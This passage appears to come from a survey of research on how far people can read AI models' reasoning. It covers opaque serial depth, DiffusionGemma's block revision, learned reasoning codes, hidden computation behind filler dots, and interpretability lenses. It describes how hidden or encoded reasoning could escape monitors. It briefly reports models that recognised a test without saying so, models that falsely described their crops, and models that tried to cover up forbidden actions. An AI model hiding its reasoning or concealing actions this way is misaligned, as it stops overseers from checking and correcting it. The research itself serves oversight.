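DeepEyes evidently doesn't need its crops. The sharp drop in the other two models' performance is harder to interpret, because they often detected that the crop was wrong and requested new ones until they reached the limit. Forcing them to answer at that point recovered only part of the loss. Qwen3-VL-8B usually didn't need correct crops, but wrong ones sharply lowered its performance. A large drop after a swap therefore doesn't prove that a model normally relies on the replaced content. The study covers only open models and cropping, so results may differ for other tools.

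Rewarding good crops fixes only half of the problem. Hou and colleagues trained their own model, CodeV, with a reward for crops that show relevant evidence, which made its crops much more relevant without lowering accuracy. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, then tested whether such models correctly describe the crops they receive. They replaced the first crop with one that either contained the object or didn't:

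| Model | Reports an object that is absent | Denies an object that is present |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

CodeV had learned to crop the right place, but it usually followed the crop with a false statement that the object was not there.

Zhao and colleagues blame training questions that a model can answer without a crop. When they repeated the training of DeepEyes, its accuracy without crops rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, but its rate of false reports of absent objects also rose, from 51.7% to 100%. They therefore trained their own model, FaithTwI, on questions it answered better with the correct crop than without it, and rechecked which questions qualified as the model changed. They didn't supervise the reasoning steps directly. FaithTwI had low error rates in both directions, and its accuracy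 on small objects in large photographs was 90.1%, up from 78.5% for the model it started from.

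## Language models whose steps pass through words or codes

Most current language models write out reasoning in words before they answer, as the image models in the last section do between crops. They lack the separate phrase states of the Transformer Grammars described earlier, but their written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, is another kind of bottleneck, because long computations have to pass through tokens that people can read.

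A transformer computes each token in a fixed number of layers. Later tokens can draw on the internal states of earlier ones, but each layer can read only from the layers below it. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only if the model writes it as a token. In the running example, [MAX 2 3 [MIN 4 7] 0], a model might write that the inner list gives 4, then evaluate the outer list with that 4 as part of its input.

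Unlike a recursive network, a language model can look back at the 4 and the 7 at any time, so it may not need the written result. Written tokens limit only how many operations the model can perform in sequence without showing a result.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify this limit. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Adding four numbers takes three operations but has a depth of two, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results.

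People then mark the points they can read, such as the tokens a model writes. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two readable points that doesn't pass through another one.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply the activation function | 2 |
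| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add up four numbers, apply the activation function | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add up four numbers | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

If this network runs three times, with each output becoming the next input, the whole computation has a depth of 27. The opaque serial depth is only 9 if people can read the two numbers passed between runs, and 27 if they can't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems to have a large total depth but a small opaque serial depth, so that they can reason at length without long stretches that people can't read.

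Strictly, a network's depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large network, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's open Gemma 3 language models, they range from 4,490 for 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the larger figure. But if a model fed its internal vectors back into itself instead of tokens, the depth would grow with every step.

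The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people, or another model standing in for them, can answer questions about the reasoning from those points alone. They also suggest considering how the model was trained. A language model first learns to imitate human text, which favors using words roughly as people do. Later training that rewards only correct answers weakens this argument.

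### A model that revises whole blocks of text

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, had to make this decision for a real model. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds, rather than writing from left to right. After each round, it passes on the current tokens and one extra vector for each position. This vector is an average of the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token at that position.

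The matching ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, has an opaque serial depth of at most 21,235. DiffusionGemma's bound is 608,016 (28.6 times as large) if the blended vectors count as unreadable, and 23,571 (1.1 times as large) if they count as readable. The larger bound assumes all 48 rounds, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut that bound to about a third. Both ratios are rough because they compare upper bounds. On Gemma 3, the same software gave bounds about 28% higher than a hand calculation.

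To check whether the vectors are readable, Engels and colleagues kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position and gave all the others the same small probability. The model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests didn't fall. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% didn't lower them either, so the model doesn't need the less probable tokens in the blend for these tasks.

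However, the remaining tokens kept their exact probabilities, which can also carry information, as they did in the soft concept bottlenecks described earlier. A list of eight tokens may therefore leave out some of the information DiffusionGemma uses.

The researchers also checked what the tokens were, using 800 requests from real users. They counted a token as explained if it matched or closely resembled the final token at the same position or at any position up to ten places away. More than 85% of the tokens above the 3% threshold passed, even in the first rounds. The test is lenient, because around a thousand different tokens can pass at each position.

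Many of the top eight tokens failed the same test, particularly in late rounds. By then the model is often nearly certain of one token, and the other seven are probably noise, though Engels and colleagues can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning. The 3% threshold is therefore better evidence of readability than the top eight.

### Snapshots and process

Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, where people understand snapshots of a model's state, from algorithmic transparency, where they can use the snapshots to work out how the model reached its output. The tests above concern only variable transparency. DiffusionGemma's process is harder to follow because any token can change in any round.

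In one example, the researchers asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer to come before the reasoning. An ordinary model would have to write its answer before any reasoning. DiffusionGemma wavered between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, then settled on 9. After working out the square roots further down the block, it changed the 9 to 8, which is correct. The finished text doesn't show that the reasoning came before the final answer.

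In another, the model had to continue a series in which each number depends on earlier ones, and write "Gold" instead of any 3 in the units place. In the series 5, 8, 13, 21, for example, 13 becomes "1Gold". When DiffusionGemma succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and replaced it once they had settled. The 3 was necessary for the calculation but appears only in the snapshots.

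Engels and colleagues don't know how often this happens. In standard tests, a second model tried to detect facts about the reasoning from the written text, and it did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. But DiffusionGemma's outputs in those tests ran over many blocks, and it writes the blocks in order, like an ordinary model. The tests therefore provide less evidence about reasoning within a single block.

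### Reasoning in learned codes

Written reasoning is slow, so some researchers train models to reason in vectors instead, which people can't read directly. As a compromise, the model in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reasons in a sequence of codes from a learned list of 10,000, and a separate decoder translates the codes back into English.

To make the codes, they turned about a million pieces of written reasoning into images of text. A network compressed each image into a few vectors and replaced each vector with the nearest entry in the codebook, using the straight-through estimator for training. They then added the codes to a language model's vocabulary and trained it to write codes before its answer. The table gives accuracy, with the average length of the reasoning in brackets:

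| Test and model size | No reasoning | Codes | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems, 4 billion parameters | 26.2% | 63.3% (6.5 codes) | 81.2% (127 tokens) |
| Harder mathematics, 8 billion parameters | 33.5% | 54.0% (29.5 codes) | 69.4% (311 tokens) |

The codes make the reasoning much shorter and keep more than half of the benefit of writing it out. A code chosen from 10,000 carries at most 13.3 bits, so 6.5 codes carry at most about 86 bits.

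The evidence that people can read the codes consists of examples. In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, and she works 45 hours. The model correctly answers $460. The decoded text contains 40 × 10 = 400 and 5 × 12 = 60, but it has the name Ethan instead of Eliza, includes the phrase "extra comic pays", and never adds the two amounts. Chang and colleagues consider errors in names and units inconsequential. That is probably true of the wrong name, but the missing total matters more because a reader can't tell whether the decoder dropped it or the model added the amounts after it finished writing codes.

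The decoder is a trained language model, so it may also add plausible steps that the codes don't contain, just as a powerful probe can do some of the computation it is supposed to detect. Chang and colleagues partly guard against useless codes by rewarding the model when a second model reaches the right answer from the question and the decoded text. This raised accuracy on the school problems from 59.6% to 63.3%. But the second model also sees the question, so it can sometimes answer without the codes.

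A better test would be to give the model Eliza's problem but replace its codes with those from a version in which she works 47 hours. If the model relies on the codes and the decoder translates them correctly, the answer should change from $460 to $484.

### A stricter rule for readable points

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) wouldn't count these codes as readable, no matter how well a decoder translated them. Under its rule, tokens are readable only if the model learned their meanings by imitating human text or similar material. The rule excludes new codes added to the vocabulary, and existing words that the model has been retrained to use as a code for some other kind of data. It also excludes blends of several tokens, so it would apparently give DiffusionGemma the higher of its two depths.

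A company could apply this rule before deciding what to build, because it requires only the design and the training plan, not a trained model. But ordinary reinforcement learning never changes the result, even if it makes a model's written reasoning illegible. The measure shows how much room a design leaves for long unreadable computations, but not whether people can understand the words.

By this measure, the depth of open models has grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth.

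### Hidden work behind rows of dots

A model with a small opaque depth can still do some of its work without writing it out. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two large open models questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and put a row of dots between the question and the answer. The dots are meaningless, but each one gives the model another position at which to compute, so it can do more operations in parallel with almost no increase in serial depth.

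Filler such as dots, counting or the alphabet improved accuracy. One model, Kimi K2.5, could produce the filler itself, and 25 counting tokens then raised its accuracy on chains of equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

Brauer and colleagues looked for the hidden intermediate values with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output layer to its earlier internal states and lists the highest-scoring tokens. They subtracted what was typical across examples and added up the scores over all the filler positions. The table shows results for DeepSeek V3. "Found directly" means that the hidden value, or both values for the sum of two facts, were among the top two tokens of the right type. For the last column, another language model received the top 50 tokens, but not the question, and had two guesses.

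| Task | Accuracy, no filler | Accuracy, filler | Found directly | Found with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact plus a given number | 54% | 72% | 85% | 94% |
| The sum of two facts | 21% | 24% | 35% | 82% |
| A letter in a name the model must recall | 61% | 70% | 67% | 93% |
| A chain of equations | 31% | 61% | 82% | 83% |

The recovery rates cover only questions that the model answered correctly. When a question requires adding numbers from two facts, the first number tends to appear at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answers wrongly, the two numbers are still readable but the sum is missing, so a person can see that the model recalled the facts but failed to add them.

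The judge's scores overstate how directly people can read the numbers. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two true numbers in the list with random ones, the judge still scored 39%. It probably used background knowledge to infer the atomic number from other tokens, such as the name of an element. On the equations, where the names were meaningless, the judge added almost nothing.

The interventions are more convincing. For questions with one fact, the researchers copied the internal states at 100 dots from a run with a different fact into the current run. The answer that was right for the other run rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's possible outputs, and became its output 13% of the time. On the equations, the other run's answer rose from 236th to 15th place but became the output only 6% of the time.

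Unlike a strictly recursive network, the model still has access to the original question after such a swap, so one would expect only partial success. Brauer and colleagues also copied only the 12 positions where the first of two numbers was often readable. This produced 93% of the effect of copying the whole row, while copying the other 41 had little effect. So the model largely uses the number from the positions where people can read it.

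Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with intermediate values that fit into a word or a number, and the models had not been trained to hide them. An intention to deceive might be much harder to find, because no single token expresses it. Their method also requires access to a model's internal states, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

They also compared the dots with written reasoning on the equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as when the model answered immediately. With written reasoning, each value appeared in the internal states just before the model wrote it. On this simple task, at least, the written numbers reflected what the model was computing.

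### The computation between tokens

Even if every written value is readable, the text may not explain how the model got from one to the next. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a language model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each ten-second round, the person can read the board and add one word. The board has to hold what the person needs to continue, but not the calculations in between, and the person may use abbreviations that nobody else understands.

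They illustrate both points with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, a program multiplies each number in the list so far by the number in the same position of the reversed list, then adds the products. After 14, this gives 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. The written sequence contains none of these multiplications. A program could also calculate two numbers at a time and write only the second, which would leave out half of the sequence.

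The numbers may not mean what they seem to. A program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one, so that the list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. People could catch this trick, because applying the formula to the first five written numbers gives 1,002 instead of 52. A more complicated code might be much harder to notice.

Interventions can help with both problems. If someone changes the 14 to 15 before the program continues, the method above gives 44. A program that instead used a shortcut, tripling the fifth Catalan number to get the sixth, would give 45. Without the change, both programs write the same sequence. Language models are harder to test this way because they can correct the altered step, as some of the image models did when they received the wrong crop.

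Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a readable point is only a snapshot, but reply that language models learned from human reasoning, so their text often lays out the method. Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still answered correctly, so the text does not always show the method. Researchers have to test how far the text can be trusted for each model and task.

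The same gap exists in trees, but it is much smaller. A 4 at the node for [MIN 4 7] doesn't show how the network found the minimum. In the two-number arithmetic network, though, each merge takes so few operations that researchers could work out all of them, while Gemma 3 may perform thousands in sequence between one token and the next.

### Translating internal states into text

Researchers can also translate a model's internal states after training, without changing the model. The logit lens is the simplest way to do this. The AI company Anthropic developed another method, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a state at one layer affects later output. In Brauer and colleagues' test with two facts, the Jacobian lens gave nearly the same results as the logit lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results in which an improved version of the Jacobian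 lens found intermediate values more reliably than the original.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that produces whole sentences instead of the lists of tokens these lenses give. One language model describes an internal state in words, and a second tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. The two are trained to make the rebuilt state accurate, much as the compression network described earlier learned to rebuild a sentence from one vector.

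This training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or understandable to people, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. With much stronger training, the two models might develop a code that people can't read. Sheffield and colleagues don't count such heavily optimised descriptions as readable.

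Only the second model has to rely on the words. Claude still computes with its full internal state, so it can use information that the description omits or gets wrong.

Demand for such tools is growing because written reasoning may be getting less informative. In Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

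Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey writes that the concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's internal states directly. The team also investigates cases of model misbehavior, such as attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.
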